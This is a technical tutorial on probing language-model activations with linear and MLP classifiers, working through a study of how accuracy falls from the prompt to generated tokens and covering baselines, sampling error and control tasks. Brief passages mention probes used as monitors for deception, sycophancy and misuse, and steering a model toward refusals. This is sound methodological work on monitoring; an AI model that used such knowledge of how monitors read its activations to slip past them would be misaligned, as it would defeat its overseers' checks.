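# Linear and MLP probes on language model activations: how accuracy depends on layer, token position and probe type

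## What a probe is and what it reads

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input. While the model processes a text, it computes a long list of these numbers for every word or piece of a word. A researcher records them for a few thousand texts with known labels (positive or negative review, spam or ordinary message) and trains the probe to predict the label from the numbers alone. This training does not change the language model. The probe's accuracy is the share of new texts it labels correctly.

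Probing predates today's language models. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Probing layer by layer with linear classifiers goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which can take readings at many places at once without affecting what they measure. Probes have since been deployed to monitor models for deception and misuse. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), which measured probe accuracy on film reviews and text messages at several layers and tokens, attributes their appeal to how little extra computation they need, since the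 model already computes the activations.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current probing work on language models concerns decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Kazei (2026) uses in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 28 blocks.

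Each block has an attention step and then a feed-forward step. Neither step replaces the token's vector. Each one computes an output and adds it to the vector, so every token carries a running total through the model. This running total is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around it. Write h(k) for the stream after block k. Leaving out the rescaling that models apply along the way, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give a block as:

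h′ = h(k−1) + attention(h(k−1))

h(k) = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

The stream after block k is the embedding plus everything blocks 1 to k have added. Information that enters the stream stays there unless a later step cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some steps do this.

A probe reads an activation, which is the vector for one token after one block. Papers use "layer" in different ways. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) read the stream after each attention step and each feed-forward step, which gives them 26 reading points in a model with twelve blocks. Khatri reads only after whole blocks, so layer 24 means the stream after block 24. Kazei points out that the software library he used rescales the last block's output before recording it, so the saved "layer 28" vector is not exactly the stream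 that left block 28.

The feed-forward step applies the same transformation to each token separately. Attention is therefore the only route by which information gets from one token's stream into another's. For every token, an attention head (a block has several, working in parallel) computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token t gives to token s is

weight(t, s) = softmax over s of [ query(t) · key(s) / √d ]

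where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then sums the values with these weights, and a further matrix maps the result back into token t's stream.

Attention in a decoder-only model is causal, so s runs only from the first token up to t. In the invented review "a clumsy thriller that somehow works", the activation at "clumsy" depends only on "a clumsy" at every layer, so no probe on that token could learn how the sentence ends. The activation at "works" can depend on all six words.

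### Prefill and decoding

A model generates text in two stages, which produce different activations. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this is possible because all the prompt tokens are available from the start. Prefill produces an activation for every prompt token after every block.

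The model also uses the final activation at the last prompt token to produce the first answer token. It multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score. As Kazei puts it, the activation is one linear projection away from these scores.

Then decoding begins. The model feeds the new token back in as input, runs it through all the blocks and gets the next token, and so on, one at a time. Each new token's attention steps need the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Causal attention guarantees that those have not changed, because an earlier token cannot draw on a later one, so the model stores them in a key-value cache and never recomputes them. In the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), slightly simplified, with F for the model and y(t) for generated token t:

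prefill: (y(1), cache) = F(whole prompt, empty cache)

decoding: (y(t), new cache entries) = F(y(t−1), cache)

The second line means that a generated token has no activation of its own when the model picks it. The model computes that activation one step later, when it processes the token as input.

| Stage | What goes in | New activations | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The whole prompt | Every prompt token, after every block | Generated token 1 |
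| First decoding step | Generated token 1 | Generated token 1, after every block | Generated token 2 |
| Fifth decoding step | Generated token 5 | Generated token 5, after every block | Generated token 6 |

The cache holds keys and values but not the residual stream, so anyone who wants to probe a residual stream activation has to save it or run the probe while the model is computing it.

### The classifier

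Belinkov writes the model as a function f and its representation of an input x at layer l as f_l(x). The probe is a second function g that maps f_l(x) to a predicted property. Researchers train g on its own labelled dataset after they have trained f. Belinkov uses this notation because the probe's accuracy depends jointly on the probe, the model and the datasets used to train each. For a language model, accuracy also depends on the token position.

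The simplest probe for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to the label "positive". The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. It returns "positive" when p is above one half, which happens exactly when w·h + b is above zero. This divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary. Alain and Bengio use the version for many classes, softmax(Wh + b), which is equivalent when there are two classes. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the cross-entropy, which is −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so training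 cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a hidden layer between the activation and the verdict:

p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b)

W and c compute a set of weighted sums, called the hidden units. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and v combines the results. Khatri's MLP-1 has one hidden layer of 256 units, and his MLP-3 has three such layers. (The feed-forward step inside a transformer block is also an MLP, but it is part of the model being probed.) Replacing negative values with zero lets the probe's decision boundary bend. Suppose a label were positive when two entries of the activation had the same sign and negative otherwise. No single weighted sum can separate those cases, but a few hidden units can. On Qwen3-1.7B's activations, an MLP with 256 hidden units has about 525,000 parameters to learn, compared with 2,049 for logistic regression.

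Khatri standardizes each activation before giving it to either kind of probe, subtracting each entry's training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation. This doesn't let a linear probe represent anything new, because a weighted sum of standardized entries is also a weighted sum of the raw entries with different w and b. But it does affect training, because residual streams contain a few entries far larger than the rest, which would otherwise dominate the early steps whether or not they were related to the label. The means and standard deviations have to come from the training examples only. Kazei refits them for each training split so that no information about the test examples leaks into the probe.

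### One review, from text to verdict

Suppose the test sentence "a clumsy thriller that somehow works" is labelled "positive", and the tokenizer splits "clumsy" in two, which makes seven tokens. The probe's numbers in this example are invented, but the sizes are those of Qwen3-1.7B. The model looks up an embedding for each token and runs the seven embeddings through its blocks. After block 18, the researcher copies the vector at "works", which has 2,048 numbers, standardizes it and feeds it to a logistic regression already trained on labelled reviews. The weighted sum plus b is 1.4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.80, so the probe predicts "positive", which matches the label. Khatri's film-review data, a collection of sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, has 1,066 test sentences, and accuracy is the fraction of them that the probe classifies correctly.

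Khatri gives the model only the text of the film review, with no instruction, and the model continues it. The vector at "works" passes through blocks 19 to 28 and yields the first generated token, perhaps a full stop or "despite". If the researcher probes generated token 20 instead, the label is still that of the original review, but the probed token is one the model wrote.

### Decodable is not the same as used

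A probe that scores well shows that the label can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method. It arises because training a probe does not involve the model's own output.

Experiments have shown this gap. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) included an artificial task in which the probed property was random noise and could not help the model. Probes on the trained network, an older recurrent design, still recovered the property well above chance. More recently, Kazei fitted two linear probes on a transformer, Qwen3-1.7B, to distinguish questions it would refuse from those it would answer wrongly. One probe read the last block's output before the final rescaling and the other read it afterward, and their accuracies were almost the same, at 88.9% and 89.4%. He then pushed the model's activations along each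 probe's direction by about 0.9 times the activation's own length. Pushing along the post-rescaling probe's direction turned the first generated token into the opening of a refusal in 92% of held-out cases, compared with 41% for the other probe's direction.

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, Barez and colleagues recommend causal tests such as steering and patching. Steering pushes activations along a direction. Patching copies part of an activation from one input into the model's run on a different input and checks whether the output follows. A spam filter or a misuse monitor only has to detect something, and Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection without proof of causal use. They also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. The information may be present in a form that the probe cannot read.

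### Why layer, token and probe type are choices at all

The seven-token review and the twenty tokens generated after it produce 27 tokens × 28 layers = 756 activations in Qwen3-1.7B. All of them have the same length, so a researcher could attach a probe to any one, but probes are more accurate on some than on others.

Alain and Bengio's linear probes became more accurate with depth. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. They found this slightly paradoxical, because a network that processes an image layer by layer cannot add information about the image. Their explanation is that later layers hold the information in a more convenient form, much as a photograph of a lion could warn someone in time when the same file printed as raw code could not. Depth can also help in transformers because attention brings in information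 from other tokens in each block. A single token's activation can therefore gain information about the text, even though the model as a whole cannot. For example, the embedding of "works" holds nothing about thrillers, but later activations at that token can.

The choice of token matters because causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. An early prompt token therefore lacks the rest of the sentence. The last prompt token has access to the whole sentence, as does every generated token through the cache. But a generated token's activation must also carry what the model needs to continue its own text, so how much of the review's sentiment remains in it has to be measured.

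A linear probe can find only what a single weighted sum of the activation's values can pick out, so it may miss a label that is encoded nonlinearly. An MLP probe can detect more of these labels, but it can also memorize its training examples, in which case its score partly reflects its ability to memorize. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on random control labels.

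## Measuring probe accuracy over a grid of layers and token positions

A researcher can find where a label is easiest to decode by training a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position and testing all of them on the same held-out texts. Khatri did this for three models, at four layers and four positions. His subject was numerical noise, and he reports accuracies by position only in an appendix, but they make a good worked example because he describes each step and gives results for three kinds of probe.

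### Choosing and splitting the texts

Khatri trained probes on two collections of short texts with yes-or-no labels. Rotten Tomatoes contains 10,662 sentences from film reviews, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* lists 5,331 as positive and 5,331 as negative. The other collection contains 5,574 text messages, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *SMS Spam Collection* page, and the source counts on that page add up to 747 spam messages. Most of the spam comes from a British web forum where people complain about it, and most of the ordinary messages come from a university corpus in Singapore, so a probe could score well partly by distinguishing British marketing from Singaporean student chat.

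Khatri removed duplicate messages, which left 5,159. If a message appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can get it right from memory, and its accuracy then overstates how well it would do on new messages.

The next step is to divide the texts into a training set for the probe to learn from, a validation set for deciding when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. Rotten Tomatoes has an official split of 8,530, 1,066 and 1,066 sentences. For the text messages, Khatri aimed for 70%, 15% and 15% and assigned each message by a hash of its content. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is the same every time, so a given message lands in the same set in every run. The resulting test set has 804 messages. Fixed sets make the cells of the grid comparable. If the probes at block 16 and block 24 had different test messages, some of the difference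 in their scores would come from the messages.

This only works with a stable hash, and Python's built-in hash function can give the same text a different value each time the program starts. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which probes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, numbers its groups of related texts in sorted order instead of using that function.

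Related texts should be kept together when the data is split into training and test sets. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. It puts all items built on the same base question in the same part. Otherwise, a probe could learn to recognize the question and appear to have learned the property.

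### Running the models and saving activations

Khatri probed Llama-3.1-8B, a base model trained only to continue text; Qwen3-8B, which has had post-training; and Gemma-3-4B, which was tuned to follow instructions. He gave them the raw text without a chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. The last prompt token is therefore the end of the review or message itself, and is often a punctuation mark. For instance, one validation example on the Rotten Tomatoes card ends with "pancakes.", so its last token is probably the full stop. He also padded each text on the left to 128 tokens so that the last tokens of all texts in a batch line up.

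After processing the prompt, each model generated 20 tokens by greedy decoding. Khatri saved the residual stream after block 3 and after the blocks at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth:

| Model | Total blocks | Blocks he probed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 3, 16, 24, 32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 3, 18, 27, 36 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 3, 17, 26, 34 |

At each of these blocks he saved the activations at the last prompt token and at generated tokens 5, 10 and 20, which makes 16 activations per text. Each of Llama's activations has 4,096 numbers, so the 10,662 film sentences take up about 2.8 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. A researcher can then train any number of probes on the saved activations without running the model again.

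Off-by-one errors are easy to make when extracting activations from generated tokens. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documentation describes the saved states as a nested list with one entry for each generated token, each containing one entry per layer. The first entry comes from prefill and holds the prompt's activations, so the activation of generated token 5 is in the sixth entry. If a program stops generating as soon as it picks token 20, it has to run the model for one more step to get that token's activation.

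Khatri ran the extraction nine times for each model and dataset, once for each combination of three batch sizes (4, 8 and 16 texts) and three numerical formats. The fp32 format uses 32 bits per number, while fp16 and bf16 use 16 and divide them differently between range and precision. Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number fp16 can hold, 65,504, and every fp16 vector he saved from its three deeper blocks was invalid, so he discarded all of Gemma's fp16 results.

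### Training one probe per cell

For every cell of the grid, Khatri trained a logistic regression and the two MLPs, always on activations from batch size 4. Before the Gemma exclusion, this gives

3 models × 2 datasets × 3 formats × 4 layers × 4 positions × 3 probe types = 864 probes.

Dropping Gemma in fp16 removes 96 of them and leaves 768.

All the probes are trained to minimize cross-entropy with Adam, a standard optimizer, using a learning rate of 0.001 and one update per 256 examples. For the film sentences, an epoch (one pass through the training set) takes 34 updates. Training stops after 100 epochs, or earlier if the validation loss has not improved for 10 epochs. The MLPs also use dropout, which switches off a random 10% of hidden units at each update to discourage memorizing.

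These settings are fairly ordinary. The MLP in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* has the same optimizer, learning rate, maximum number of epochs and patience. But that study joins the activations of three tokens into one vector of 10,752 numbers, compresses it to 128 numbers, and trains a single probe on it, so its accuracies cannot be broken down by token.

Papers can also use "logistic regression" to mean different fitting procedures. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how models retrieve items from a list in the prompt, uses a standard solver with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Khatri mentions no such penalty and uses early stopping to limit overfitting. The two procedures can produce different weights from the same activations.

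The last step is to run each probe on the test texts. Khatri tested every probe under all the available batch sizes and formats. The simplest result is the matched accuracy, where the test activations come from the same layer, position, batch size and format as the training activations. Each cell of the grid has its own probe, so the matched accuracy at generated token 20 is for a probe trained on activations from that token. It does not measure how well a probe trained on prompt tokens would do there.

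### Accuracy from the prompt to generated token 20

The table gives Khatri's matched accuracies in percent. Each number is an average over the four layers and the formats available for that model, so it is an average of twelve probes for Llama and Qwen and eight for Gemma.

| Model | Probe | Sentiment: prompt | token 5 | token 10 | token 20 | Spam: prompt | token 5 | token 10 | token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
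| Gemma-3-4B | LR | 85.5 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 97.7 | 96.5 | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MLP-1 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | MLP-3 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LR | 87.4 | 83.5 | 79.2 | 75.4 | 98.1 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP-1 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 77.9 | 73.6 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP-3 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
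| Qwen3-8B | LR | 86.2 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 97.7 | 96.5 | 93.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP-1 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP-3 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 96.7 |

Accuracy falls from each position to the next for every model, task and probe type. On sentiment, the drop from the prompt to token 20 ranges from 8.4 points (logistic regression on Gemma) to 13.0 points (both MLPs on Llama). On spam, logistic regression loses 6.1 to 7.0 points and the MLPs lose 1.9 to 3.3.

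When accuracy is near 100%, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in errors. On spam, logistic regression on Llama misclassifies an average of about 15 of the 804 test messages at the prompt and about 72 at token 20, nearly five times as many. On sentiment, its errors roughly double, from about 134 of the 1,066 sentences to about 262.

On average, the sentiment probes lose accuracy fastest at the start. They lose 3.5 to 5.7 points between the last prompt token and generated token 5, or about one point per token, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 points per token between tokens 10 and 20. Llama is a partial exception, as its logistic regression and MLP-1 probes each lose 3.9 points up to token 5, then 4.3 and 4.8 points respectively between tokens 5 and 10. Four positions are too few to say much more about the shape of the curve. Without a measurement at generated token 1, we can't tell whether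 accuracy drops suddenly when generation begins or declines steadily over the first five tokens.

The ranking of the models also depends on token position. On sentiment, probes on Llama are the most accurate of the three models at the prompt and the least accurate at token 20, for all three probe types. Llama is the only base model of the three, but it also differs from the others in many other ways, so three models are too few to tell whether post-training is responsible.

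Probe type has little effect on accuracy for sentiment, but on spam the MLPs' lead over logistic regression grows from less than 2 points at the prompt to more than 5 at token 20.

### What the averages leave out

Averaging over layers hides a large difference in accuracy. At the prompt, Khatri reports 75.1% on sentiment for block 3 and 89.7% to 90.0% for the three deeper blocks. The table's averages of about 86% are therefore about 11 points too high for block 3 and about 4 points too low for any of the deeper blocks.

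Another of Khatri's results suggests that the fall is not a product of the averaging. Using probes on the last block alone, he compared pairs of runs that differed in batch size, format or both; about 40% of the pairs also differed in GPU type. For texts where both runs had picked the same tokens at every position he checked, accuracy over the two tasks together was 94.6% at the prompt and 91.7%, 89.5% and 87.7% at generated tokens 5, 10 and 20, a fall of 6.9 points. The middle layers could still behave differently.

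A heat map avoids this problem by showing the accuracy for each combination of layer and position. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) plots one for probes trained to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. The paper uses relative positions, measured by how far through the text a token is, which suits reasoning traces of very different lengths. Khatri's absolute counts are easier to interpret when every continuation has 20 tokens. Averaging over numerical formats matters much less than averaging over layers, since matched accuracies in his study differ by at most 0.4 points between formats.

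The effect of chance in training is harder to judge. Khatri trained each probe once, with one random seed. For an MLP, the seed sets the starting weights and which units dropout switches off. He reran the whole sweep on the saved activations with the same seed and got the same accuracy for every probe. This confirms that his pipeline is deterministic but doesn't show how much the scores would vary with another seed, which he lists as a limitation. *Shifting Mechanisms* handles this better by fitting each probe eight times, with 1,000 new training prompts and 1,000 new test prompts each time, and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

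Without something like that, small gaps in the table are not worth interpreting. Gemma's three probe types score 85.4%, 85.5% and 85.6% on sentiment at the prompt, and another seed could easily change the order. The seed is much less likely to explain a fall of 8 to 13 points that recurs in three models. The nine sentiment rows are not independent, though, because they all use the same 1,066 test sentences, and the three probe types read the same activations within each model.

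Khatri used the same learning rate and stopping rule in every cell, which is a sensible way to keep the comparison fair. But if those settings suit activations at the prompt better than activations at token 20, some of the fall in accuracy comes from poorer probe training rather than a loss of information. He did not tune the settings for each cell, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall is due to each.

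The results may not generalize beyond the study's two binary tasks, short texts and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models continued the texts without instructions, so the generated tokens did not necessarily relate to the label. A model asked whether a review was positive might show quite a different pattern. Khatri also expects safety probes to be more sensitive to numerical noise than his, since they have to work at low false-alarm rates on harder data.

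### Searching the grid for a single probe

Khatri's grid measures how accuracy varies, but someone who wants to deploy a probe has to choose one cell. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict, before a model had generated anything, whether it would solve a mathematics or programming problem. They searched over layer, token position and L2 penalty strength together. The candidate positions were the tokens that the chat template adds after the question, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, and the penalty took eight values from 0.001 to 10,000. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers and five such tokens, this gives 28 × 5 × 8 = 1,120 candidate linear probes per dataset.

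The procedure selects the candidate that does best on validation data and evaluates it once on the test set. Because the penalty is tuned separately in each cell, a layer is less likely to be passed over only because a single fixed penalty suited it badly. However, the search identifies the best candidate and provides little information about the rest of the grid.

The test set has to stay out of the search because the best of a thousand validation scores is partly due to luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues report validation and test scores for 19 combinations of model and dataset. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 being chance. The test score is lower than the validation score in 15 of the 19. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a large set of competition problems, it drops from 0.891 to 0.846. Anyone who picked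 the best cell from Khatri's test accuracies would likewise need fresh texts to get an unbiased estimate of the probe's performance.

The largest drop in the set, from 0.761 to 0.286, is for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This drop is probably due more to the test set than to the probe. The test set has 30 problems, and the model solves about 96% of AIME problems at that setting, which leaves perhaps one or two failures to rank.

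The paper describes its selection method inconsistently. The main text describes five-fold cross-validation, but the appendix describes a single 20% validation split, which fits the listed dataset sizes (6,000 training and 1,500 validation problems for MATH). The difference may not matter much with 1,500 validation problems. For AIME, however, a single split would score each candidate on only 149 problems, while five-fold cross-validation would use all 747.

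## Baselines, sampling error and controls

The minimum comparison for a probe's accuracy is the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. An accuracy of 91% is far above this baseline if the two labels are equally common, but only matches it if 91% of the texts have the same label.

Rotten Tomatoes is balanced, so its baseline accuracy is 50%. According to the readme of *SMS Spam Collection v.1*, 86.6% of its text messages are legitimate, so always predicting "legitimate" gives a baseline accuracy of 86.6%.

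Khatri removed 415 duplicate messages but does not report how many spam messages remained or how many are in his test set. The baseline would fall to 85.5% if all the removed messages were legitimate, or rise to 93.6% if all were spam. Neither extreme is likely, and 86.6% is a reasonable working figure.

### Skill: accuracy above the baseline

To compare tasks with different baselines, we can rescale accuracy so that the majority rule scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1:

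skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is the net share of the majority rule's errors that the probe avoids. On spam, where the majority rule scores 86.6%, a logistic regression probe on Llama's activations scores 98.1% at the prompt, which gives (98.1 − 86.6) / 13.4 = 0.86. At generated token 20 it scores 91.1%, which gives 0.34.

| Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression | Baseline | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, token 20 | Skill, prompt | Skill, token 20 |
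|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 50.0% | 87.4% | 75.4% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Spam | 86.6% | 98.1% | 91.1% | 0.86 | 0.34 |

The sentiment probe loses more accuracy than the spam probe (12 points compared with 7), but the spam probe loses about twice as much skill.

The 0.34 is sensitive to the uncertain baseline, though. It would be 0.39 with a baseline of 85.5% and 0.11 with a baseline of 90%, and at 93.6% the probe would do worse than the majority rule. The prompt figure changes much less, from 0.87 with a baseline of 85.5% to 0.81 with a baseline of 90%.

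### When accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy and skill both weight a missed spam message and a false alarm equally. Suppose 108 of Khatri's 804 test messages are spam, about the same share as in the full collection. The logistic regression makes about 72 errors at token 20. If all of them are missed spam, it catches only about a third of the spam. If all are false alarms, it catches all the spam but flags about 10% of the legitimate messages.

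Balanced accuracy distinguishes these cases. It is the average of the probe's accuracy on spam and its accuracy on legitimate messages, so it would be 67% in one case and 95% in the other. Always predicting the majority class gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is therefore a good choice when both classes matter equally but one is rare.

Unlike all these measures, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which the probe switches from one label to the other, only on how the probe ranks the examples. If a probe's scores are all slightly too low, its accuracy suffers but its AUROC stays the same. AUROC therefore suits comparisons of how well activations at different layers or positions separate the classes, since the threshold can be set later.

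A spam filter or misuse monitor has to run at a particular threshold, usually one with few false alarms. The relevant measure is then recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of spam the probe catches when the threshold is set so that, say, 1% of legitimate messages trigger it. Measuring this takes a lot of data, because with about 696 legitimate test messages, only the seven highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. Khatri computed AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate but reports only how much they changed between runs, so his paper doesn't show how either one falls from the prompt to token 20.

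### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different accuracy. For an accuracy a measured on n independent texts, the standard error is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

For sentiment, with 1,066 test sentences, the standard error is 1.0 percentage points at 87.4% accuracy and 1.3 points at 75.4%. For spam, with 804 messages, it is 1.0 points at 91.1% and 0.5 points at 98.1%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a sentiment score of 75.4% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 78%.

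Most of Khatri's accuracies by position average twelve probes, and it is tempting to conclude that this divides the standard error by √12. It would if each probe had its own test texts, but all twelve have the same ones, and an ambiguous or mislabelled review is likely to fool most of them. If k probes have equal standard errors and the correlation between their errors is r, the standard error of their average is

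SE × √( (1 + (k − 1)r) / k )

Averaging k = 12 probes whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.7 reduces the error by only 15%, and adding more probes can't reduce it below √r times the original. Averaging over numerical formats helps least, because the three formats produce almost the same predictions. At the prompt, switching a last-block probe from fp32 to bf16 activations changed only 0.12% of its predictions.

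### Comparing two probes on the same texts

Shared test texts do help when comparing probes. Suppose two probes classify 959 and 938 of the 1,066 sentences correctly, or 90.0% and 88.0%. If the scores were independent, the 2-point gap would have a standard error of 1.4 points and could easily be chance. But sentences that both probes get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. A paired test uses the disagreements. Let b be the number of sentences that only the better probe gets right, and c the number that only the other gets right:

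gap = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gap = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If b = 41 and c = 20, the standard error is 0.7 points and the gap is 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence of a real difference. If b = 111 and c = 90, the gap is the same size but is only 1.5 standard errors. McNemar's test is the usual way to turn b and c into a p-value, which is the chance that a fair coin would split b + c tosses at least this unevenly.

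Khatri does not report these counts for pairs of layers or positions, but his accuracies are enough to calculate the largest possible paired standard error. For logistic regression probes of sentiment in Llama, it is largest if the prompt and token-20 probes never misclassify the same sentence, so that b is all 262 errors at token 20 and c is all 134 at the prompt. The standard error is then 1.8 points, and the 12-point fall in accuracy is more than six times as large. The same calculation for spam gives 1.1 points, against a fall of 7, so sampling error in the test set can't plausibly explain either fall.

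Sampling error could easily explain smaller gaps. On sentiment at the prompt, the average accuracies for Khatri's three deeper blocks span 0.3 points, or about three sentences out of 1,066. Even if two equally accurate probes disagreed only on those three sentences, one of them would get all three right by chance one time in four.

These formulas assume that the test items are independent, which was not the case in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026). Sun and Kazakov ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent that calls software tools, such as one that looks up an order. They trained a logistic regression on its activations to predict whether the output of one call supplied an argument of a later call. Their 1,129 pairs of calls came from only 105 runs of the agent, and pairs from the same run have a lot in common. So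 they used a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random resamples of whole runs and recomputing the score each time. The probe's AUROC was 0.869, with a 95% interval from 0.801 to 0.930. A standard formula that treats the pairs as independent would give an interval less than half as wide.

### Control labels and selectivity

A probe can beat the baseline by a wide margin by memorizing its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to check for this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task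 minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy on the real tags by memorization.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that memorization is easier on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

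This control does not directly apply to film reviews. Each review appears only once, so memorizing its random label does not help on new reviews, and test accuracy should be near chance whatever the probe's capacity. To measure memorization, the random label has to belong to something that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as the identity of the probed token. Shuffling the labels of whole texts is still useful for detecting leaks between the two sets.

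Positions in the text can also recur, and a probe can exploit this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Activations from earlier in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position couldn't distinguish between them. Against the second control, all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on had positive selectivity, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

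One random shuffle of the labels is not enough, because the control score also varies by chance. Sun and Kazakov shuffled their labels 500 times and got an average AUROC of 0.491 and a maximum of 0.565, far below the real probe's 0.869. They report p < 0.0001, but 500 shuffles can't establish a p-value below about 0.002, even if none of them reaches the real score.

Control tasks themselves have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the control unlike real language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the control task just memorizes each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a random-tag control, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison,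 although the paper's other experiments had pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Representations that make words easier to recognize would also raise it, as Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers suggests. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right, because the probe may have found the property or may have got its score another way.

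### An untrained model and a surface-text decoder

Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on a real but trivial pattern in the data. In Sun and Kazakov's data, for example, a classifier given only five numbers describing the order of the calls reached an AUROC of 0.792. The probe reached 0.869, so much of its performance could be matched without activations.

One way to find out what the model's training contributed is to repeat the experiment on a copy with random weights. Such a copy still gives different words different vectors, and its attention steps still mix tokens, so a probe can sometimes do well on it. Sun and Kazakov gave a probe the five position numbers together with activations, first from the trained model and then from a randomly initialized one:

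| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Change from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.792 | – |
| Position and trained model's activations | 0.869 | +0.078 |
| Position and random model's activations | 0.738 | −0.053 |

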